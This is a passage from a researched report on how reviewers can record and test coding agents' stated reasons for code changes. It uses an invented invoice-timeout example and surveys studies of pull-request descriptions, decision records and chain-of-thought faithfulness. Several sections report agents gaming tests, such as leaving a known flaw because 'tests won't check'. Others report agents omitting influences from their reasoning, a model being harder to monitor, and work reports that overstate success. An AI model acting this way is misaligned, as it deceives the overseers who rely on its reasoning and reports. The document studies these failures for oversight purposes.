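The two studies also measure different things. Embedding similarity mainly measures whether two texts are about the same subject, so a false description can still score high. "Raises the timeout because production queries are slow" would probably score about the same as "Raises the timeout because the test database is slow". Even the lowest CodeBERT score for any agent pull request was 0.72. Ogenrwot and Businge give no scores for deliberately mismatched pairs, so it is hard to know how much higher 0.94 is than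 the score an unrelated description would get.

Gong and colleagues tried a different embedding model as a mismatch detector, and it performed badly. It flagged 60.0% of all the pull requests, and in the annotated sample only 8.3% of those it flagged were clearly misaligned.

The other January study, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), reports a similarity between pull request descriptions and commit messages of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. Neither text is compared with the code. If the invoice agent claimed in both places that it had added tests, the two texts would match even if the tests didn't exist.

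Pham and Ghaleb also compared commit messages with code indirectly, by having a model write a new message from each diff and measuring how closely the real message resembled it. Agents did slightly better than people, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. Agents also scored higher when GPT-4o rated the quality of the commit messages out of 10, but their median was only 4, against 2 for people. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture whether a description is factually correct.

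### Newer data and tests of the stated reason

All three January studies used an early version of AIDev, whose pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 4 August 2025, according to *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026). The 8.7% rate for Copilot therefore describes a product from more than a year ago, and newer agents may do better or worse. Later studies have not counted mismatches again, but two tested whether the claims in descriptions of performance fixes were true. This is a harder standard to meet, because a description can list every edit correctly and still be wrong about what the edits achieve. *VeeReview* (2026) also points out that a fluent description does not show that anyone checked the result.

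Using data up to October 2025, Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. They counted a claim as reproduced if they saw at least half of the claimed improvement. Six claims met this standard, four partly met it and 13 failed. In a separate test of 30 merged fixes, 18 gave the claimed improvement, three gave less than claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. The researchers chose the merged fixes partly because they were practical to run, so neither result gives a general error rate.

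Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, come closest to testing the reasons that descriptions give for a change. They identified 1,343 pull requests in a newer release of AIDev that claimed to make Python software faster or lighter. In 57.3% of these, the agent supported the claim only with reasoning or not at all. Most descriptions named a mechanism, such as reading a file once instead of repeatedly. A real improvement of that kind should be visible in the operating system, for example as fewer requests to read the file.

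The researchers decided in advance which signs each mechanism should produce. A coding agent that couldn't see the description then wrote a program to exercise the changed code, and the researchers ran it on the versions before and after the change. Of the 82 pull requests they analysed, 32 made the software faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. The expected signs appeared in 34 of the 82, including 28 of the 32 that made the software faster.

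In one of the exceptions, Copilot claimed to have sped up the photo application iPhotron by loading items only when needed. The program did get faster, from 2.60 seconds to 2.28, so a reviewer who only timed it would have accepted the explanation. But it made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system and read 2.5 times as much data, when loading items only when needed should reduce both. It also ran 32 threads instead of 19, so the speedup may have come from doing more work in parallel.

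This method can make a true explanation look false, because the test program may never create the conditions in which the mechanism helps. The expected signs can also appear for another reason, which makes a false explanation look true. Among the faster pull requests, signs from the operating system appeared for 48.8% of the mechanisms that agents had claimed, but also for 28.7% of those they hadn't. The sample is also small, and up to 15 of the 82 pull requests came from a single repository.

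A reviewer could test a stated reason for the invoice timeout by running the mailing job once with each limit and comparing the results.

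## Ways to record the reason for a change

A reviewer can test the reason for a change only if someone recorded it. In the invoice example, the agent may have given its reason for the new timeout only once, in a session that nobody saved. Several tools and templates are now meant to save reasons while they are still available. They differ in who writes the reason, when it is written, and how much of the discussion behind it is saved.

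### What a team loses after the merge

Software engineers have long used "technical debt" for the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds two kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding of its system. Intent debt is the absence or erosion of the explicit goals, constraints and rationale that guide how the system evolves. Storey describes a student team that stalled in week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking other parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

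Storey argues that a team should record its intent when it makes a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Messy code is different, because a team can clean it up years later. Human developers used to leave some of their intent in the names and structure of their code, but with generated code, a team may have to write it down deliberately.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, uses the term "Decision Shadow" for the information a commit leaves out, including the alternatives considered, the reasons for rejecting them, the constraints and the known weaknesses. The commit keeps only the diff, and an agent's commit message usually just summarises that diff. A tool can't reliably recover the missing information from the code. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) presents a commit message generator that summarises what changed directly from the diff but has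 to infer why, because the diff doesn't fully reveal the intent.

Sometimes the reason for a piece of code is a remark that a person made partway through the work. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, gives an invented example in which an engineer and an agent are reworking how a service delivers webhooks (messages that one system automatically sends another when something happens). The engineer interrupts to say, "don't retry on a fixed delay — it stampedes the downstream on recovery." With a fixed delay, all the failed messages may come back at once when the receiving system recovers from an outage. The agent switches to exponential backoff with jitter, which means waiting longer after each failure, by a partly random amount.

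The engineer's opening request didn't include the reason for this code, because the constraint came later. A commit message written from the diff would probably name the method ("use exponential backoff") but not the overload it prevents. A later developer who found the random delays untidy could then remove them without knowing their purpose. Guo's own tool, Rekal, saves the session when the engineer commits the code, labels such interruptions as human steering and gives them extra weight in searches.

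### Keeping the conversation

Saving the conversation and linking it to the code requires no extra writing from anyone, but it is hard to decide how much of the conversation to link. Suppose a developer asks how to stop duplicate invoices, and the agent suggests either checking whether an invoice has already gone out or having the mail server discard repeats. They discuss both options, and the developer types "go ahead with the first". The agent makes the edit in response to that prompt, but a reviewer who sees only that prompt doesn't learn the reason for the edit. A link to the whole session is too broad, so Git AI's developers added links to single messages.

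*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that links each edit to a record called a Tasklet, which contains the prompt that changed the code, the planning prompts that led up to it, the agent's responses and the resulting edits. OpenCode, one of the three agents that Tracybot supports, has separate modes for planning and building, which show where a plan ends. For Claude Code and Codex, Tracybot uses as the planning prompts up to five earlier prompts that came from the same session and changed no files.

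Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the files just before and just after the agent edits them. When the developer commits the code, a Git note links the commit to those snapshots. A reviewer can then click a line in the editor and read the Tasklet behind it, along with any earlier Tasklets that changed the same line. If another agent later raises the timeout to 60 seconds, the reviewer can still find out why it was changed to 30.

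A Tasklet can still miss the reason for a change. If the developer said "don't touch the database settings" in an earlier prompt that also led to an edit, Tracybot would group that prompt with the earlier change and leave it out of the timeout's Tasklet. The listed contents of a Tasklet don't include tool output either. If the agent saw a query time out in a test and raised the limit without comment, a reviewer would find the new limit in the Tasklet but not the test result behind it. Both invoice edits came from one prompt, so they would share a Tasklet in which the developer mentions only duplicate emails.

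Albu and colleagues demonstrated the design to a focus group of five practitioners and two students, who asked for changes, including the history for each line. In a later survey, 21 of 24 people (87.5%) rated the Tasklet 4 or higher out of 6 as a clear way to represent the developer's intent. But 19 of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience, and the respondents were judging screenshots. Neither group used Tracybot to review code, so the survey can't establish that Tasklets help a reviewer understand a change. Albu and colleagues suggest comparing reviews with and without the tool as future work.

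### Putting the reason in the commit message

Stetsenko's proposal, also called Lore, puts a short account of the decision in the commit message. It uses Git trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a message that Git's own commands can search. The agent writes them when it commits the code, and the developer checks them. For the webhook change, a Lore message might look like this (the details are invented):

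```
Stop failed webhooks from overloading a recovering receiver

Constraint: The receiver may be down for several minutes
Rejected: Fixed retry delay | failed messages all return at once
Directive: Keep the random part of the delay
Tested: Retry times after one failed message
Not-tested: Recovery with thousands of messages waiting
```

The first line gives the purpose of the change instead of describing the edit. `Rejected` records an alternative that isn't in the final code, so a later agent is less likely to propose it again. `Directive` is an instruction to whoever edits the code next. Other trailers cover the author's confidence, how much of the system the change could affect and how hard it would be to undo. All of them are optional.

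Stetsenko argues that a commit message can't fall out of date with the code, as a separate document can, because Git stores the message and the change together permanently. But combining commits can remove the trailers, just as it can remove GitHub's links to session logs. Permanent storage also makes a wrong reason hard to correct, because the team has to rewrite the repository's history to change the message.

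The larger risk is that the agent writes its reasons after finishing the work. An agent can easily produce a plausible list of rejected alternatives for almost any change, including alternatives that never came up, although Stetsenko says it already has the context of the decision and only needs to write it down. *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review*, an essay that proposes a similar template, warns that an agent describing its reasoning afterwards can invent or sanitise it. The essay favours tools that record decisions as the agent makes them, but says most coding agents don't yet have the infrastructure for this. Its template includes a useful item that Lore lacks, a list of the developer's corrections. In the webhook case, that list would show that the engineer, not the agent, had ruled out the fixed delay.

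Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, proposes message headers that contain the prompts, with optional headers for the agent's reasoning and responses. A reviewer would get the request in the developer's own words. But Spinellis notes that people will often omit the reasoning and responses, and without them the headers would contain nothing about the timeout.

Stetsenko has not tested Lore. He outlines a six-month trial in which one team would use it and another would write conventional commit messages on the same project. One measure would be how often agents proposed an approach the team had already rejected.

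### Requiring a reason for each command

A team can make the agent give a reason before each action, rather than rely on an account written at the end. The shell tool, which the agent uses to run commands, normally needs only the command. A stricter version runs the command only if the agent also gives the type of action and a reason in free text. The type comes from a fixed list: gathering information, changing something, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, reverting an earlier change, or cleaning up temporary files. The file-editing tools require a reason too.

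The type is useful because the same command can serve different purposes. Suppose the invoice agent runs the mailing test twice. Before the first run, it declares a hypothesis test and gives the reason "If the update query takes longer than five seconds, the job will send the invoice twice; if it finishes sooner, the timeout is not the cause." Before the second, it declares a verification of the finished fix. A plain log would contain two identical commands. With the declarations, a reviewer can compare the result the agent said it expected with the result it got.

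A program can also check some declarations against the command. If the agent declares that it is only gathering information but the command deletes a file, the tool can refuse to run it. Reverted changes get their own entries, so the log keeps failed attempts that an agent might leave out of a final summary.

The agent writes each reason before it sees the command's result, so it can't adjust the reason to fit the outcome. It can still give a false reason, or a vague one such as "update the configuration to improve reliability", which would pass a length check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends storing what a tool returned separately from the model's interpretation of it. In the invoice case, the query's running time would be an observation, and "the timeout causes the duplicates" would be the agent's interpretation.

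This method works best for decisions that the agent tests by running something. If the agent chose between two designs without trying either, no command would prompt it to explain the choice. The log also omits the developer's reasons unless the agent repeats them. In the webhook case, the agent might write only "switch to exponential backoff as requested". Each reason also makes the run longer and more expensive, even a reason for listing a folder or opening a file.

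### Decision records that someone can re-evaluate

Teams wrote decision records long before they used coding agents. Michael Nygard introduced the architecture decision record in 2011 as a short document giving a decision, its context, its status and its consequences. Many teams now add the alternatives they considered. When a team changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a file of such records in every repository, because neither the code nor its tests can show the reasoning that led from a goal to a particular implementation. Of the files it recommends, research software projects are least likely to have this one.

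Agents can do part of the writing. *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) suggests telling an agent to keep a running file of what it did, why and how, and checking the file regularly. Tracybot can turn a Tasklet into a decision record when a developer asks for one. It copies in the prompts, the responses, the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose, and leaves the developer to write the reasons and consequences. This division is sensible, but a busy developer may leave those sections empty. Tracybot also changes the record's status from "proposed" to "accepted" as soon as someone commits the code, so "accepted" doesn't mean that anyone approved the decision.

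Jarmak sets a higher standard by asking that a later reader be able to evaluate the choice again. A note that the agent "selected tool A" fails because it omits the evidence and constraints at the time. Jarmak would also keep the inputs to the decision, any alternatives the system recorded, and the version of the model or rule that made the choice. A link to the current state of the repository isn't enough, because the repository will have changed by the time anyone follows it. An investigator needs the original inputs to repeat the decision under the same conditions, and without them can only ask a model to come up with a reason after the fact.

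Recording the facts behind a decision lets others check them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a widely used tool that frees disk space on GitHub's build machines. Its maintainer began writing decision records after a long break because "too much of that reasoning lived only in my head". An early draft of one record recommended turning an option off by default, but a collaborator checked the code and found that it had been off by default since 2022. The maintainer withdrew the recommendation and kept both the mistaken premise and the correction in the record. The collaborator could catch the mistake because the draft made a factual claim about the code, rather than just calling the new default "safer".

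Here is a short record for the timeout edit. The details are invented and assume that the short timeout did cause the duplicates in testing:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Raise the database timeout in `billing/database.py` from 5 seconds to 30 |
| Date and status | 5 October 2026, proposed |
| Request | "Stop the duplicate invoice emails." The developer did not mention the timeout. |
| Problem | The mailing job sends an invoice and then runs a query to mark it as sent. In a test, the job gave up on the query after 5 seconds and sent the invoice again. |
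| Inputs | Saved test output, the starting commit, the test database's settings, the agent and model versions |
| Rejected alternatives | Speed up the query with an index: needs a database migration. Mark the invoice as sent before emailing it: if the email fails, the customer never gets it. |
| Consequences | Any billing query can now hold a connection for up to 30 seconds |
| Not tested | How long the query takes on the production database |
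| Decided by | The agent; the developer has not yet confirmed |
| Reviewer's question | Could the longer limit apply to the mailing job only? |

An investigator could restore the starting commit and the test database's settings, then run the job with each limit. The entry under "Not tested" shows where the evidence is weak. If the query takes a fraction of a second in production, the test result doesn't justify keeping the 30-second limit there. Before approving the change, the reviewer can ask the developer to measure the query's production time.

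The "Decided by" entry isn't part of the usual format. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that architecture decision records have no place to state on whose authority a decision was made, what it covers or how to challenge it. Human teams could often do without these details because they were recording their own choices and could revisit them. When an agent has made the choice, a reviewer needs to know whether any person agreed to it.

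Few teams would write a full record for every timeout. Stetsenko argues that architecture decision records suit large choices, such as which database to use, and that they often go out of date because they have to be maintained separately from the code. A test can help. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that links each of the user's decisions to a specification of how the code should behave. For the invoices, a test could delay the query by eight seconds and check that the customer still gets exactly one email. If someone later lowered the limit to five seconds, the test would probably fail and lead them to the record.

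### Full conversations or summaries

A full conversation is too long to read for every change. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions with about 2.7 million transcript turns, or roughly 460 per session. On average, only about nine of those turns contain the agent's replies or reasoning. Much of the rest is tool activity, so a reviewer looking for an explanation has to find a few passages among many commands and results.

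Ordinary text search is poor at finding the right session. Guo scored search methods by how high they ranked it, with 1 meaning always first and 0.5 meaning always second. On a documentation project, a simple word search of the raw transcripts scored 0.005. It scored 0.021 after Guo's tool had split the transcripts into labelled turns, and the tool's best search method scored about 0.31. Guo tested his own tool on his own projects, but the low scores for plain search suggest that a folder of saved transcripts would be of little use to an investigator in a hurry.

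Summaries are quicker to read, but whoever writes one has to guess what later readers will need. Albu and colleagues object that summaries leave out the options people considered and the reasons for their choice. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) gives some idea of how much is lost, though it covers design documents and the reviewer was a model. The model found 94.8% of the decisions missing from a document when it also had the conversation behind that document, and 62.4% when it had the document alone. The conversation made almost no difference to finding defects visible in the document itself.

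*AfterVibe* (2026) compared two kinds of summary by having an agent rebuild code from each. Summaries developers wrote for reviewers scored 4.23 out of 6, while specifications a program extracted from the conversation scored 5.06. The developers' summaries typically omitted design decisions and constraints on how the code should behave. The difference may matter less in review, because the reviewer already has the code, but reviewers often have to ask about the omitted decisions and constraints.

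A summary's wording matters as well as its length. *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can learn from earlier work, found raw logs too long and noisy to reuse directly. It gives two summaries of the same bug in the web framework Django. One describes a form field that can show duplicate options, and the other adds that the duplicates come from a database join that returns a row for each matching record. Only the second would help someone judge whether a fix addresses the cause.

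A team can keep both the full record and shorter versions of it. Jarmak recommends leaving the original unchanged and deriving the shorter versions from it for particular purposes, since nobody can restore material that a summary has overwritten. Guo applies the same idea to questions about why a team made a decision. The answer to one such question was scattered across several sessions, and a search with four terms gave the model too little to answer it. About 30 relevant turns, totaling only about 2,100 tokens (units of text), were enough. This was a single question, and another model judged the answer, but the result suggests that a reader may need only a small part of the history, provided that someone kept all of it.

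Searching recorded sessions can't recover reasoning that never appeared in them. Guo attributes his tool's failures to such missing reasoning, except when the tool sent a question to the wrong kind of search. Full conversations also take up storage and can expose people. Some of Tracybot's survey participants worried that companies would use the conversations to monitor developers.

### Whether a good commit message is enough

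Many programmers doubt that anyone needs the conversation with the agent. mandel_x's post on the programming forum Hacker News, *If AI writes code, should the session be part of the commit?*, drew 388 comments. The commenter 827a asked, "Who is served by persisting these sessions?" and said they probably contain a lot of noise, wrong turns and faulty code. 827a would keep the first prompt, which often contains most of the specification, and a summary of later changes, perhaps in the commit message. Another commenter suggested asking the agent to write a good commit message based on the session. A third, jedberg, commits the project description and the agreed plan along with the code, though others complained that such files pile up or go out of date before the work is finished.

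Others in the thread wanted to keep the sessions for future AI systems, which might read them more easily than people can and find places where the code differed from what the developer wanted. A sceptic replied that "it could be useful" would justify storing almost anything.

The commit-message view is convincing for the webhook change. The engineer had already explained in one sentence that a fixed delay would overload the receiver when it recovers. Putting that sentence in a comment above the retry code would protect the code better than saving a session that the next developer might never open.

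Agents don't write such messages consistently. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) rated 70.4% of 2,823 agent commit messages as high quality, which broadly means that they gave a rationale as well as a description. For Codex the share was only 31.3%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that most agents wrote good messages less often for new features and for bug fixes like the invoice change than for documentation or tests. Even a highly rated message may give a false reason.

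A commit message contains only what its author thought worth mentioning. If the agent raised a timeout to get past a slow test database and the developer never noticed, neither is likely to explain the change in the message. The session log might still show the test that timed out just before the edit. A team that relies on commit messages would therefore do well to keep its session logs for at least as long as it might need to investigate a failure.

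## Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones

The record of a change can contain reasons written at three points. Before acting, a reasoning model writes working text, often called its chain of thought. When it makes the edit, it may write a message to the user, such as "Raising the timeout so the query can finish". Afterwards, it may explain the edit in a commit message, a pull request description or an answer to a reviewer.

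Reasoning written before an edit can be part of its cause, because a model writes one piece of text at a time and what it has already written affects what comes next. An explanation written after the edit can't be part of the cause, though it may still report the cause correctly if the earlier reasoning is in the model's context. Even reasoning that came first may not have influenced the edit. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks.

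### What users can see of the reasoning

Users of commercial models usually can't read the reasoning in full. According to Anthropic's documentation, any reasoning text customers receive from Claude is a summary, and many models omit even that by default. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview as one of these models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

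OpenAI also provides summaries on request but not the raw reasoning, according to an April 2026 copy of its developer guide. In October, *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) still described the reasoning of the OpenAI models it tested as not publicly available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't have this restriction, so most outside research on faithfulness uses them.

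A section called "reasoning" in a commercial model's session log is therefore probably a summary of what the model wrote. Suppose the invoice agent wrote, "The test database is slow, so I'll raise the limit to get the test through." A summary might mention only that the agent adjusted the database settings, and the reviewer would have no way to know what was missing.

### Planting a cue

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know something that influenced the model's answer, so they add a hint to the prompt. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and record the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with the hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning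 mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young reports, the paper used six kinds of hint with questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

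Both of those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it falsely reminded them that they had chosen the same answer before.

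These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgment was broader. For the same set of answers, the overall rate was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another method. None of these numbers is the probability that a particular reason is true.

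Young's comparison of the reasoning with the final answer matters more for a reviewer. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final message misses most of the disclosures.

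### Cues that arrive through tools

A coding agent gets most of its information from files, searches and test output, while the hints in these tests were part of the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether it matters how information reaches the model. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's own leanings, such as emails or browsing history. They put the same evidence either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

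When their answers followed the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to say so if the evidence of those leanings came from a tool result rather than a user message. The share of answers that followed the leanings without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. If coding agents behave the same way, an agent that set the timeout to 30 because of a comment in a configuration file would be less likely to mention that reason than if the developer had told it to. But Gema and colleagues didn't test code, and following someone's political views is quite different from following a comment in a file.

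They also told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about the user's message, rather than more about the tool result. Requiring an agent to list its reasons in a template may therefore produce a fuller record that is no more faithful.

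### False claims in coding agents' reasoning

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning on real programming tasks was true, not whether it was faithful. If an agent raises a timeout because it wrongly believes a query is slow, and gives that as its reason, its rationale is false but faithful. The same rationale would be true but unfaithful if the query really were slow but the agent had set the timeout to 30 out of habit.

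The study covers 400 runs by four open-weight models. A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the reasoning, about 191 per run, and an agent compared each with the original code and documentation. After manually checking a sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false. Most of the false claims named real functions and files but described their behaviour incorrectly, which makes them hard to spot by reading.

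False claims were almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones, because agents often corrected themselves or never relied on the claim. Still, Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 failed patches to at least one false claim. In one case, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users in the forum software NodeBB. Its reasoning about whether capital letters mattered ended with "Probably exact". But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before saving it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

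To check these links, the researchers replayed each run to just before submission, corrected one false claim and asked the agent to revise its patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Correcting a claim also alerts the agent to the defect, so the result supports, but does not confirm, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the claims caused the defects. An agent told that NodeBB ignores capital letters would probably fix the tag check whatever its original reason for writing it. A fairer test would also include replays in which the agent was told about the defect without any mention of the claim.

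In the other 61 failed patches, the researchers found no false claim that they could link to a defect. Some contained mistakes that the agents never discussed in their reasoning. One agent wrote a patch file by hand and declared 77 lines for a block that had 81, which cut off the end of a new file. The agent hadn't written any reasoning about the number, so no record of its reasons would explain that edit.

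### Treating a reason as a claim about the code

The model that wrote the code also wrote the reason for it, and experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them. A reviewer can't tell which reasons are faithful. One could conclude that logs of reasons are worthless, since nobody can properly question the model to check them.

A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change mostly doesn't need to know whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. "The job sends the invoice again when the query takes longer than five seconds" is a claim about the billing service, which anyone can test by delaying the query and counting the emails. If the claim is true, the timeout change is well justified even if the model wrote 30 out of habit. If it is false, the reviewer has found a problem, as happened with the agent's claim about custom functions in cattrs. A reviewer could check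 the NodeBB guess by typing the tag in capitals.

The reply is right about approval, but the reviewer still has to choose what to test. In failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led directly to a defect. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the claims the final patch relies on and hedged claims such as "Probably exact", which mark something the agent never checked.

A tool can also build a justification the agent never wrote. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system that collects evidence from a run, reconstructs a chain of reasoning from the reported bug to the repair, and checks whether the evidence supports each link. This can help a reviewer decide whether a patch makes sense, but even if the chain is sound, the agent may have reached the patch in a different way.

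### When the agent's aim matters

Testing the claim doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing a different aim. "With a 30-second limit, the mailing job finishes" is true whether the agent wanted to stop the duplicate emails or only to get a test to pass. The difference matters because an agent that only wants to pass tests will probably take shortcuts in other places the reviewer hasn't thought to check. It may also leave out the claims that would reveal those shortcuts.

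Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was adding a missing JavaScript function in the web browser qutebrowser. The agent knew that its version would wrongly show up when a web page looped over a list, but left the flaw in because "tests won't check". The patch passed, and every claim about what the function returned could have been true. Only the agent's reasoning showed that it had narrowed the task to what the tests would check.

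AI companies read agents' reasoning for the same purpose. In 2025, OpenAI gave a monitoring model the reasoning, actions and outputs of an agent working on programming tasks, and reported that the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the unit tests. OpenAI calls this monitorability, which it defines in a later post as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It is a looser standard than faithfulness, since reasoning can leave out many influences and still reveal that the agent took a shortcut.

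That standard has become harder to meet. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A reviewer therefore has less reason to expect misconduct from Astra, but its clean reasoning is weaker evidence that none occurred.

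Training methods affect how much a model's reasoning reveals. During training, automated graders score the model's work, and the scores shape its later behaviour. OpenAI aims to keep these graders from seeing the reasoning. If a grader penalised reasoning that mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of learning not to take them.

AI companies have sometimes graded their models' reasoning during training by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened in some of its training, but found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that a similar mistake affected around 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that this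 significantly reduces confidence in that model's reasoning. Customers who receive only summaries of the reasoning can't check for such effects themselves.

### Rerunning the task without the stated cause

An investigator can test a stated cause by removing that cause and checking whether the agent still makes the edit. Suppose the invoice agent said it had raised the timeout because a query ran past five seconds in a test. The investigator restores the starting commit, the request and the model version, then runs the task several times with the slow test database and several times with a fast one. If the agent raises the timeout about equally often with either database, the slow query probably wasn't the reason.

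One run of each kind would prove little, because an agent can make different choices on the same task. Suppose the agent raised the timeout in four of five runs with the slow database and one of five with the fast one. If the database's speed had no effect, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. With eight of ten against two of ten, the chance falls to about 2%. Gema and colleagues similarly ran each question three times and matched every answer with one from a run without the cue.

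Even precise rates don't show whether the slow query made the difference in the original run. Suppose the agent's true rate of raising the timeout is 80% with the slow database and 20% with the fast one. Then in every 100 runs with the slow database, the agent raises the timeout in 80. It would have done so anyway in at most 20 of those, so the slow query made the difference in at least 60. The investigator can't tell which group the original run belongs to. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) has a similar limit. It compares coding agents' runs step by step and can locate where failed and successful runs diverge, but it can't explain exactly why a particular run failed.

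What to remove depends on which explanations the investigator wants to tell apart. Speeding up the database would show whether the agent raised the timeout because of the slow query or out of habit. It wouldn't show whether the agent was trying to fix the duplicates or get a test to pass, since the slow query could lead it to do either. To find that out, the investigator could keep the database slow and remove the failing test. If the agent still raised the timeout, passing that test can't have been its only aim.

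Full reruns can also diverge long before the edit, so that some never reach the same decision. Wang and colleagues replayed their runs from the end partly because starting from the false claim could have produced a patch too different to compare. Restarting just before the edit, with only the query result changed, would be a cleaner test. But Anthropic now rejects requests from some accounts if anything before an encrypted block of reasoning has changed. The customer can remove the block and continue, but the model then chooses without the reasoning that led up to the choice.

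## Whether the log shows that the work was done and checked

If an agent claims in its closing message that all tests pass, a reviewer can check this against a log entry that records the test run's command, time and result. The entry is evidence provided that the result came from the testing tool and wasn't written by the model. The reviewer can check whether the tests ran on the finished code and passed without knowing why the model made the claim.

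Agents' reports on their own work often contain wrong or unsupported claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of the work. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim conflicted with the records or went beyond what they supported. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this figure is not the share of reports that contain false claims.

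Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured they would exist, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The agent's routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the result was false, and the user discovered this only by running the server.

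### When a task counts as verified

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, give a rule for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim of completion. Both work at Intel, and Soei is their design for a system that keeps the two apart. Under their rule, a finished task counts as verified only if a check meets three conditions:

- It passed.
- It ran after the last edit for the task.
- It used the files that the task changed, or the component they belong to.

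If no check ran after the last edit, the task is unverified. If one ran and failed, the task is contested. Here is the rule applied to an invented sequence from the invoice session:

| Time | Event | Status of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | The agent adds the duplicate check to `billing/mailing.py` | Unverified |
| 09:42 | The agent raises the timeout in `billing/database.py` | Unverified |
| 09:45 | The mailing tests run and pass | Verified |
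| 09:47 | The agent simplifies the duplicate check | Unverified |
| 09:48 | The agent reports, "All tests pass" | Unverified |

The report at 09:48 is true of the code as it stood at 09:45, and a reviewer who searches the log for a passing test will find one. But if the agent reversed a condition when it simplified the check, customers could be getting duplicate invoices again. Rerunning the tests at 09:49 would show whether the simplified check still prevents them.

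Even the "verified" at 09:45 is justified only if the tests used both changed files. Many test suites replace the real database with a simple stand-in to save time. If this one does, the tests never used the new timeout, and the log contains no evidence about it.

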